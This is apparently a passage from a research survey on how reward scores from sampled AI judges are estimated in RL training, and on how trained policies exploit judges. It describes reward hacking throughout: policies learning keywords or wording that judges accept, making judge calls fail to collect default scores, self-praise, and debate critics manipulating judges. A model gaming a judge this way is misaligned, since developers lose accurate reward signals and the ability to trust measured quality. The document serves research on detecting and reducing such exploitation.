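A developer could also try to remove noise by running the judge at temperature zero (greedy decoding). In the RAR² experiments, this made verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15 percent compared with sampling at high reasoning effort. Current judges still vary when they sample. When three of them each graded the same 100 finance and law answers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times for 76 percent of answers, Claude Opus 5 for 62 percent and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash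 for 40 percent.

A judge whose scores are perfectly repeatable can still be sensitive to wording. In the *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* experiments, Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero gave identical scores each time it scored the same travel plan. When the researchers reordered or reworded a plan without changing its content, the scores changed, with a variance of up to 1.7 on a ten-point scale. Repeated calls on one version cannot detect or average out this error, and a policy in training can learn which wording scores higher.

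## Can a policy raise its score by exploiting the estimator itself?

A policy can raise θ, the probability that the judge accepts its response, by learning wording that the judge accepts more often. Its score would then rise even if θ were measured exactly. If the estimator is biased, the policy may also be able to raise its expected score without raising θ.

Bias in the estimator affects training only if it makes the ranking of responses by expected score differ from their ranking by θ, the probability that the judge accepts a response. If every expected score is 0.05 above θ, or equals 0.2 plus half of θ, the response with the highest θ still has the highest expected score. A policy can exploit the estimator if it can write two responses to the same prompt such that the one with the lower θ has the higher expected score. Training then tends to shift the policy towards the response with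 the lower θ. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring responses more likely whatever the reason for their scores.

### Counts of verdicts keep the order

Suppose a judge gives n independent yes-or-no verdicts on every response, and the score never falls when a no becomes a yes. Then a response with a higher acceptance probability p never has a lower expected score, however biased the score is.

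To see why, we can generate the verdicts by drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting each number below p as a yes. We use the same numbers for two responses, one with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0.6. If the numbers are 0.15, 0.47, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.91, the first response gets one yes and the second gets three. Every number below 0.4 is also below 0.6, so no set of numbers can give the first response more yeses than the second. The second response therefore scores at least as high for every set of numbers, and also on average.

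Calculus gives the same result. If f(k) is the score for k yeses, the slope of the expected score as p increases is

n × sum over k of P(k yeses among n − 1 verdicts) × (f(k + 1) − f(k)).

No term is negative, and for p between 0 and 1 the slope is positive as long as f rises somewhere. This result covers the share of yeses, majority votes, thresholds, logarithms with pseudo-counts, and shrinkage with a fixed weight. Many of these are badly biased estimates of p, but none reverses the order of two responses. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't reverse it either, because for any two different counts, the response with the higher p is more likely to get the larger one, and the division never changes which of two scores is higher.

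The proof requires both responses to have the same number of valid verdicts. Suppose the software adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no. A response with p = 0.35 and eight valid verdicts has an expected score of 3.8/10 = 0.38. A response with p = 0.30 and only two valid verdicts has a higher expected score, 1.6/4 = 0.40, because the imaginary verdicts pull its score further towards one half. The raw share of yeses avoids this problem, since its expected value is p for any number of valid verdicts.

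### Averages over criteria and prompts can reverse it

Many systems judge a response on several criteria and average the results. Suppose response A meets one criterion with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, while response B meets each with probability 0.68. A is better on average, at 0.70 against 0.68. If the software takes a majority vote of five verdicts on each criterion, A's expected score is (0.991 + 0.500)/2 = 0.746 and B's is 0.809, so B scores higher. The vote ranks the responses correctly on each criterion, but it shrinks A's lead on the first from 0.22 to 0.18 and widens B's lead on the second from 0.18 to 0.31.

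The score also affects which prompts a policy improves on most, since it cannot improve on all of them at once. The slope of the five-vote function is 30p²(1 − p)², which is 1.875 at p = 0.5 and 0.243 at p = 0.9. A small gain in p therefore raises the expected score nearly eight times as much on a prompt where p = 0.5 as on one where p = 0.9. The policy may end up with a higher average vote but a lower average p than if its reward had been the share of yeses.

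### Graded probabilities can reverse a single pair

When scores come from token probabilities, the order of two responses can reverse even for one prompt and one criterion. Suppose we swap "yes" and "no" in the earlier example of a judge with clear and muddled traces. For a confusing response, half the traces are clear, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.90, and half are muddled, with a = 0.16 and b = 0.04. The judge accepts this response with probability θ = 0.13/0.60 = 0.217. A steady response gets a = 0.30 and b = 0.70 in every trace, so its θ is 0.30. The table shows the expected scores when the software averages first and then divides.

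| Traces (K) | Confusing response (θ = 0.217) | Steady response (θ = 0.300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.236 | 0.300 |

With one or two traces, the confusing response has the higher expected score even though it is worse. If a policy writes each response half the time and trains with the plain policy gradient, the average update, before multiplying by the learning rate, changes the log-odds of the confusing response by +0.008 with two traces and by −0.009 with four. Training therefore favors the confusing response with two traces and the better one with four. The gap narrows as K grows but does not close completely. Even with eight traces, the confusing response would outscore a steady one with θ = 0.23.

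The reversal occurs only because the muddled traces lean towards "yes". If they leaned towards "no", the bias would lower the confusing response's score, and training would favour responses that are easy for the judge to follow.

If the estimator normalizes within each trace before averaging, taking more samples does not close the gap. The confusing response averages 0.450 at every sample size, so it outscores any steady response with θ below 0.45.

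Training and selection do not always favour the response with the higher expected score. With two traces, the confusing response beats the steady one only when both its traces are muddled, which happens a quarter of the time. GRPO with two responses per group uses only the sign of the score difference, so if a group contains one of each, the average update favours the steady response. Best-of-N selection can instead favour the confusing response. If eight of 16 candidates are confusing and eight are steady, a confusing one wins 90 percent of the time with two traces and 95 percent with four. With four traces, the confusing response has a lower expected score than the steady one, so those wins come from noise, not bias.

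### Calls that return no verdict

A training system must give every response some reward, even if the judge never reaches a verdict. Suppose the system calls the judge n times, takes the share of yeses among the valid verdicts, and records a default score d if every call fails. The expected score is

θ + (1 − v)ⁿ(d − θ),

where v is the chance that a call returns a valid verdict. Whenever d is above θ, a response gains from making the judge fail. A default of 0.5 may look neutral, but it is a reward for any response that the judge would usually reject.

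Some systems instead count each failed call as d and average over all n calls. The expected score is then θ + (1 − v)(d − θ), and making more calls does not bring it closer to θ. The next table compares the two rules for a response with θ = 0.20 and v = 0.60.

| Default score | One call | Four calls, default only if all fail | Four calls, default for each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.195 | 0.120 |
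| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.208 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.220 | 0.520 |

With a default of 0.5 and one call, this response outscores one with θ = 0.30 that always gets a verdict. Making four calls and using the default only when all of them fail nearly removes the advantage. But the policy's responses affect v, and extra calls help much less if v falls far enough. At v = 0.10, all eight of eight calls fail 43 percent of the time, and the expected score is 0.329.

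A default of zero removes the incentive to make the judge fail, but it can rank responses in the wrong order. With one call, a response with θ = 0.70 and v = 0.60 has an expected score of 0.42, below the 0.50 expected for a response with θ = 0.50 that always gets a verdict. Averaging the raw "yes" probability has the same effect, because it estimates θ times v. Both rules favor responses that are easy to judge, which a developer may want, but they can underrate a good response to a hard question.

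Leaving out responses the judge fails to score also gives them a default score, which in GRPO is roughly the group's average. If that average is 0.50, a response with θ = 0.20 has an expected advantage of −0.30 when the judge reaches a verdict and zero when it doesn't, so training makes the response less likely only in the first case.

Failures can be too rare to matter when a developer evaluates fixed responses. Lukassen and colleagues treated refusals, errors and exact ties from typed decision models as missing verdicts and excluded them because there were so few. But failures were common among the off-the-shelf reasoning models that Khalifa and colleagues prompted. During training, a policy's responses can also become different from those on which the developer measured the failure rate.

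### Rubric scores with a changing denominator

A rubric score is usually the weight of the criteria a response meets divided by the total weight. If the software leaves out criteria that the judge marks as inapplicable, the denominator depends on the response. Suppose a rubric for medical advice has five equally weighted criteria, two of them about drug interactions. A response that meets four of the five scores 0.80. Another response never mentions drugs, so the judge marks the two drug criteria as inapplicable. The response meets the other three and scores 3/3 = 1.00. It would have scored 0.60 if the omissions had counted as failures.

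If the judge consistently marks the criteria as inapplicable, sampling more verdicts would not help, because the score is then an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity. If the judge does so only on some calls, the score is a ratio with a random denominator, and it is too high on average when the excluded criteria are the ones the response is least likely to meet.

*RAR²* avoids this problem within a group because it drops a criterion for every response, including those that arrive late, and divides their scores by the same remaining weight. A response therefore can't raise its score relative to the others by shrinking its own denominator. Dropping a criterion can still change which response scores highest, because a response that failed only that criterion moves up.

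Experts who checked the method's decisions on finance and law tasks could say that a criterion should not count for a particular response, and did so for 13 to 15 percent of the items, depending on the judge. A rubric that removed criteria separately for each response would therefore have many chances to change the denominator.

### Propensity overfitting

The closest precedent is learning from logged data. A website's log may record which advertisement the old system showed each visitor, the probability that it would choose that advertisement (the propensity), and whether the visitor clicked. Developers want to train a new policy on this log without showing anyone new advertisements. The plain importance estimator multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the propensity.

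*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes how training exploits this estimator, a problem it calls propensity overfitting. Its example, restated here with rewards instead of losses, has k possible inputs and k possible actions. The action that matches the input earns a reward of 2, and every other action earns 1. The log comes from an old system that chose actions uniformly at random, and no input appears in it twice.

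A new policy can repeat the logged action for every logged input. Each weight is then k, the number of actions, so the estimated reward is at least k. With 100 actions, the estimate is at least 100, although no policy can earn more than 2 and the repeated actions earn about 1.01 on average. Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the incentive, because all rewards are then zero or negative. A policy that avoids every logged action now gets weights of zero and an estimate of zero, which equals the true value of the best policy.

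The plain estimator is unbiased for any policy that the developer chooses before seeing the log. Training chooses the policy using the log, so it can end up with one whose estimate is far too high on that log. Stored judge verdicts carry a similar risk, because the policy can adapt to a fixed sample of them.

Swaminathan and Joachims used the average weight to detect the problem, because its expected value is 1 for any fixed policy. They then divided the estimate by that average, a correction called self-normalization. The result is a weighted average of the logged rewards, so it stays within their range. Adding a constant to every reward also adds the same constant to the estimate. In the example with 100 actions, the copying policy's estimate falls from at least 100 to about 1.01.

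Both estimators were tested on four datasets in which a policy assigns several labels to each item. Both versions capped the weights and penalized estimates with high variance. With the plain estimator, the trained policy's average weight was between 0 and 0.27 when all losses were positive and between 1.2 and 5.4 when all were negative. With self-normalization, it stayed between 0.82 and 0.98 in both cases.

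Exploiting the estimator could severely reduce accuracy. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, a policy trained with the plain estimator got 17.3 labels wrong per item when losses were positive, worse than random guessing, but 2.2 when they were negative. With self-normalization, the policy got 2.1 wrong in both cases. Without the variance penalty, however, the self-normalized version got 3.6 wrong, slightly more than the 3.4 of the system that produced the log.

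*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that the original account of propensity overfitting gives an example but no formal definition. It instead defines "bandit error", the gap between learning from a log like this and learning when the reward of every action is known. The average weight is still useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) used weight diagnostics to discard policies with unreliable estimates.

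### How a policy can game self-normalization

Self-normalization keeps the overall average weight at one, but it lets the policy shift weight from one input to another. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of situation. In a good situation, one action earns 1 and the rest earn 0. In a bad one, half the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy earns 1 in good situations and −1 in bad ones, so its true value is 0.

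Suppose the log contains one action per situation and only one positive reward, which is 1. A policy can choose the action that earned it and choose unlogged actions everywhere else. Every other weight is then zero, so the self-normalized estimate is 1. The policy may still perform badly, because an unlogged action may earn −5 where the logged one earned −1. In a hospital, such a policy would look successful by avoiding the treatments that doctors gave to the sickest patients. Those patients would drop out of the estimate, although the policy would still have to treat them.

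Adding a constant to the rewards does not help, because the self-normalized estimate moves by the same constant. Liu and colleagues also warn that a validation set may not reveal the problem, since a policy that avoids the treatments given to the sickest patients in one half of the data may do the same in the other. To address this, they restrict the policy to actions that appear in the log for the same or a similar situation.

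The test used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, where 0 is the value of random treatment and 100 that of the best policy trained directly in the simulator. A method with self-normalization and a variance penalty reached 77, but its estimate on validation data was 16 points too high. With the added restriction, the value was 96 and the estimate was 1 point too low. The improvement in value is uncertain because there were only five runs and the score of 77 had a standard error of nearly 15.

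On records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, the restricted policy scored 92 and the unrestricted policy scored 87. These scores are weaker evidence because they are themselves self-normalized estimates, computed on held-out patients. But the restricted policy's estimate used more of the data, with an effective sample size of 437, compared with 289 for the unrestricted policy.

A policy can also move outside the range of logged actions. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) discuss recommendation systems that try out settings only within fixed limits. If the new policy puts some probability beyond those limits, the expected weight falls below one. Jeunen and colleagues warn that training may then push the policy to the edge or past it to shrink the estimator's denominator. The numerator shrinks too, so the estimate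 rises only if logged rewards are higher near the edge. The estimate then describes only the part of the policy inside the limits.

Replacing the division with an additive correction does not remove the incentive. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the estimate

β + average of w × (r − β),

where w is the weight, r the reward and β a constant. For a fixed β and a fixed policy, this is unbiased. Jeunen and Gupta prove that with the best β, its mean squared error in large samples is no higher than that of self-normalization. But a policy that avoids every logged action has weights of zero and gets an estimate of β. Here β acts like the default score for missing verdicts, and the policy gains by avoiding any logged action with a reward below it.

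Self-normalization is still a reasonable way to evaluate a policy chosen in advance. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking* that with n records and rewards between 0 and 1, the bias for a single action is at most (6σ² + 2σ)/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. With σ = 1 and a thousand records, the bound is 0.008. It does not cover a policy that training has selected for its high estimate on the same records.

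A policy has much less control over a judge's score than over these estimates. With logged data, the policy's own probabilities determine the weights, and the training software can compute exactly how to change them. A judge's valid mass depends on the text of the response, and because the judge's traces are sampled afresh, the policy has no fixed sample to memorize. The policy would have to learn by trial and error which kinds of text make the judge produce muddled traces that lean towards "yes".

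### How large the incentive can be

The Hartley–Ross bound limits how much a policy could gain from the bias of a pooled score. For a valid-verdict rate of v = 0.95 and K = 8 traces, the coefficient of variation of the average mass is at most √(0.05/(0.95 × 8)) = 0.081, and the standard error of the score is at most about 0.5/√8 = 0.177. The bias is therefore at most about their product, 0.014. In general, the limit is roughly √((1 − v)/v)/(2K), which gives the following values.

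| Valid-verdict rate (v) | 2 traces | 8 traces | 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

At v = 0.95 with eight traces, a confusing response could outscore a steady one that has a higher verdict probability only if the two probabilities differed by less than about 0.014. If both scores were biased, in opposite directions, this gap could be up to 0.028. Most biases would be smaller, because reaching the limit requires an almost perfect relation between a sample's valid mass and its score.

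The relevant v is the individual response's. An average v of 0.95 could mean that nine in ten responses always get a verdict and the tenth gets one only half the time. The limit for that tenth response is 0.063, and training could make such responses more common if they scored well. Default scores can create a larger incentive than the ratio. At v = 0.95, counting each failed call as 0.5 adds 0.025 to the expected score of a response with θ near zero, regardless of the number of calls.

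No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect with AI judges. The RAR² experiments varied the number of verdicts per criterion, but this changed both the noise and the filter. RAR² also scores each criterion by its share of yes verdicts, so its gains provide little evidence about the bias of pooled token probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues measured how irrelevant cues change a judge's verdicts, which is a change in θ itself.

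To test this directly, researchers could train several policies with the same judge and number of traces, varying only the formula that turns the traces into a score. They would then need to measure θ and v for the resulting responses with many fresh judge calls. If the score rose while θ did not, and the gap disappeared with an unbiased formula, the estimator would be responsible. At v = 0.95 and eight traces, the effect would be hard to detect, because researchers might need about 1,300 scored responses of each of two kinds for a difference of 0.014 between them to reach twice its standard error.

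## What have trained policies been seen to exploit?

Researchers have trained many policies on rewards that contain errors, some made by a judge and others planted by the researchers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, most of them on mathematics and code. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors usually just delay learning. But if a policy can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, these errors can stop its progress or destroy what it has learned, even if they are rare at the start.

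An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the wording. A sampled judge makes both kinds. If its verdict probability θ is higher for some wrong responses than for others, that difference is systematic, and training can shift the policy towards the responses with higher θ. For a given θ, whether a particular call returns yes or no is random, and no policy can learn to predict it.

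### Planted errors in arithmetic training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO with four responses per problem for 500 steps. An exact checker supplied the reward, which each run corrupted in a different way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

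| Error in the reward | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
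| Accepts any answer with a certain coding keyword | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The polite opening and the coding keyword earned the same reward but affected the policy's arithmetic very differently. Responses with the polite opening still worked through the sum, so the policy kept most of its skill and stopped improving once every response earned full reward. Responses with the coding keyword contained code-like text and an invented result, so training on them destroyed that skill.

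To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing a phrase were correct more or less often than other responses to the same problem. They then trained OLMo with 51 phrases as triggers, one per run. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers became even rarer and did no harm.

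The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse policies. Rejecting correct answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones, even when wrong rejections were very common. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

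### A loophole that works half the time

In further runs, the coding keyword triggered an undeserved reward only some of the time. When it did so 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50 percent, the policy did not exploit the keyword and learned almost as quickly as with a perfect checker.

Expected reward explains much of this. A wrong answer with the keyword earns an average reward equal to the probability that the checker accepts it. A policy that solves the problems earns an average reward equal to its accuracy, which reached 0.856 for Qwen. Solving the problems can therefore eventually earn more than a keyword that works 80 or 50 percent of the time, but not more than one that always works. At the start, however, the policy solved only about a fifth of the problems, so even a keyword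 that worked half the time earned more reward. The policy apparently learned arithmetic before the keyword could spread, which might not happen on harder problems.

For a policy, a judge with θ = 0.5 for some kind of wrong response is like this half-rate checker. The average reward for that response is 0.5 whether the developer uses one verdict or the share of yeses among twenty, so randomness in the verdicts does not remove the incentive to produce it. If a policy can solve a problem only 5 percent of the time, a wrong response with θ = 0.5 earns ten times the average reward of an honest attempt.

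The way a developer combines verdicts can make such a loophole more attractive. Suppose a judge always accepts correct answers, accepts wrong answers with the keyword 80 percent of the time, and rejects all other wrong answers. If the reward is the share of yeses, Qwen's expected reward is 0.856 for solving the problems and 0.80 for using the keyword. With a majority vote of five, the expected reward for solving them is still 0.856, but the keyword's rises to 0.942. If one yes out of five is enough, even a keyword that the judge accepts only 50 percent of the time (θ = 0.5) has an expected reward of 0.969. Correct answers still score at least as high as wrong ones under all three rules, but under the last two, Qwen gets more reward by using the keyword than by trying to solve the problems. This is a prediction from the expected rewards, since Egashira and colleagues did not test combined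 verdicts.

### How much random error training can tolerate

Suppose a judge accepts 20 percent of wrong responses and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, at random. A correct response then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate).

This is the same Youden's J as in the Rogan–Gladen correction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.2 that every response receives, so the learning signal is proportional to J.

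Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for how a policy learns. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

−η J p²(1 − p)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, and noise only makes this take longer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. Many systems also add a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. With this penalty, the final accuracy depends on J as well, so longer training may not make up for the noise.

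To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems, with independent random errors and five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
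| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every setting. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they cannot show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because GRPO also divides by σ. At an accuracy of 12.8 percent, the gap between correct and wrong responses after this division is about 3.0 with a perfect checker, 1.6 with 70 percent false rejections and 0.7 with 70 percent false acceptances. False rejections make rewards rare, but all of them go to correct responses, while with false acceptances most rewards go to wrong responses.

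Other evidence is mixed on whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) held the total amount of error constant while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic, and found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from correct ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found little difference in training on unit tests. The best average reward was 0.878 with 50 percent false acceptances and 5 percent false rejections, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. Each figure came from a single run, and Plesner and colleagues warn against generalizing from them.

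The review by Gupta and Joshi shows how much tolerance varies with the model and the set-up.

| Policy and task | Random error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Rewards reversed for 40% of questions | 72.0% correct, against 75.9% without errors |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Rewards reversed for 30% of questions | Collapse |
| Code, with unit tests | Rewards reversed for up to 15% of groups | Best reward within 2 points |
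| Code, with unit tests | Rewards reversed for 10% of single responses | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Several models, with a KL penalty and no clipping | Independent reversals | Loss of 0.2 to 30.7 points |

At 30 percent reversals, J is 0.4 overall, so the formula predicts that Llama will learn more slowly rather than collapse. But each reversal applied to every response to a question, so J was −1 for the affected questions, and training on them always favored wrong answers.

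Judge sampling noise is more like reversing the rewards of single responses than of whole groups, and reversing single responses did more harm in the code experiments. A likely reason is that many groups contain only correct or only wrong responses. Reversing every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, so the group still has no effect on training. But reversing only one creates a false difference, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation.

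### Which loopholes policies find first

A judge may have many loopholes that a policy never finds. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 patterns that judges sometimes accept even though the response contains no solution. To predict which one a policy would exploit first, they used each pattern's "exposure", the expected number of undeserved rewards it earns per training step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of responses and that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

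The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to fine-tuning data in controlled amounts before training with GRPO.

In 36 main experiments with seven judges, the policy exploited a loophole in 12. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. Ten more runs tested predictions recorded before training. The predictions were right in all six runs where exposure and one of its two factors implied different outcomes, and in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern.

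In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, the policy exploited the judge in seven of the runs on hard problems and none of the runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so the response that receives it gets a large advantage.

The policy received between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards for a pattern before its use of that pattern rose enough to count as exploitation. A judge that accepts a pattern half as often would therefore delay exploitation without ruling it out. The delay can still help by giving the policy more time to learn to solve the problems.

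Real judges have many preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one preference at a time, such as a preference for certain words or self-praise. Responses with the planted feature received a bonus of 0.5, and a second score without the bonus served as the measure of quality. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

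Policies began exploiting a preference sooner if the preferred feature already tended to appear in good responses. They began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 on instruction-following tasks, where those words were associated with slightly better responses, but only at step 460 on health questions, where they were associated with worse ones. On a health benchmark, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

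### Stronger judges and capability gaps

One theory is that a judge is easier to fool if it is weak relative to the policy. Another is that the judge's own accuracy matters most. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested both theories on school mathematics problems, in 42 runs covering 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges saw no reference solution. The table shows the changes over 150 steps for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

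| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points at any stage. Training on the correct answers raised it by 5.4 points for a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy but gave no clear gain for the smaller one.

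The results do not favor the gap theory. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its policy started accepting most of the policy's wrong answers 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.69). But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two theories statistically, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy.

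These judges wrote no reasoning trace. The reward came from their probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so each response had a fixed score. The policies therefore exploited the judges' errors rather than noise from sampling the judges or estimator bias.

### What policies learn from a judge's blind spots

A judge's errors on a few training examples can spread to a whole category. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say they did not know. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and an abstention 0.5.

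In one case, a Llama model was trained on 750 questions. It correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98 percent of new questions about former capitals that it could name before training. When the software blocked the words "I don't know", the model still gave the correct capital for 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

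Yue and Vance then changed the reward for only those 12 answers. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model refused 5 percent of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 and 90 percent when it rejected all 12. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the problem, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

A threshold greatly increased the reward lost to the judge's uncertainty. The judge gave one correct answer a probability of 0.96, but the strict setting accepted only answers above about 0.98, so this answer received no reward. If the reward had been the probability itself, the answer would have received 0.96, compared with 0.5 for abstaining.

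When the grader's errors had no pattern, the policy exploited them only on its training questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed, essentially random 35 percent of wrong answers. The policy memorized which wrong answers to the training questions the grader accepted. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to those questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of its wrong answers to new questions.

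### Reasoning judges and debate training

Reasoning makes many judges more accurate, but a policy can still learn to fool them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. They then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

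With judges that did not reason, the training score kept rising while the gold-standard score eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score also rose to a high level, but the policies had learned a formula that earned high scores from the gold-standard judge without doing what the user asked. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the creative writing of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time. Training with reasoning judges therefore did not stop the exploitation, and it led to policies that could exploit a stronger judge as well.

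*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments with debate training on competition mathematics. One model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and a judge reads both before deciding whether the solution is correct. The critic's reward depends on persuading the judge that the solution is wrong. After training, the developer keeps only the model's ability to write the first solution.

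Without the critic, the judge's reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge with emphatic formatting and exaggerated claims. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments that did not limit the length of the critic's visible criticism. A limit prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

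A developer can also train the judge to reject known tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42. A new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31 percent of the time.

### Comparing these effects with estimator bias

The loopholes that policies exploited were usually much larger than the likely bias of an estimator. In two of the settings that Lyu and colleagues tested, the judge accepted the winning pattern 61 and 69 percent of the time. The bias of a pooled score is at most about 0.014 with eight traces and a valid-verdict rate of 95 percent. A gain of 0.61 is more than forty times as large. In the plain policy gradient, learning speed is proportional to the gap in expected reward, so a shift that takes 100 steps with a gain of 0.61 would take over 4,000 with a gain of 0.014. GRPO divides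 by the standard deviation, which could reduce this difference.

Estimators can create larger incentives to exploit them when judge calls often fail. If the software counts each failed call as 0.5, a wrong response that always makes the judge call fail gets about the same reward as the half-rate keyword did. On hard problems, that is more than the policy would get by trying to solve them.

These experiments cannot show how often policies exploit such incentives, because their main comparisons varied the judge, the policy or the planted error rather than the number of verdicts per response. Egashira et al. and Rad et al. used automatic checkers, while Wang's judges gave fixed scores.

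The reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments sampled their traces, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by their normalized probabilities. If the judge reached a valid score 99 percent of the time, normalizing within a single trace could shift the expected reward by at most about 0.45 points on the scale from 0 to 9. That is too small to explain a large rise in reward, but the judge could have reached valid scores less often as the policy's responses changed. Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning judges does not isolate the effect of normalizing, because the two kinds of judges also differed in their training and errors.

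## Which estimators and sampling budgets reduce the bias?

Counting valid verdicts is the simplest way to avoid the bias of a ratio, but the default score for responses on which every call fails can reintroduce bias.

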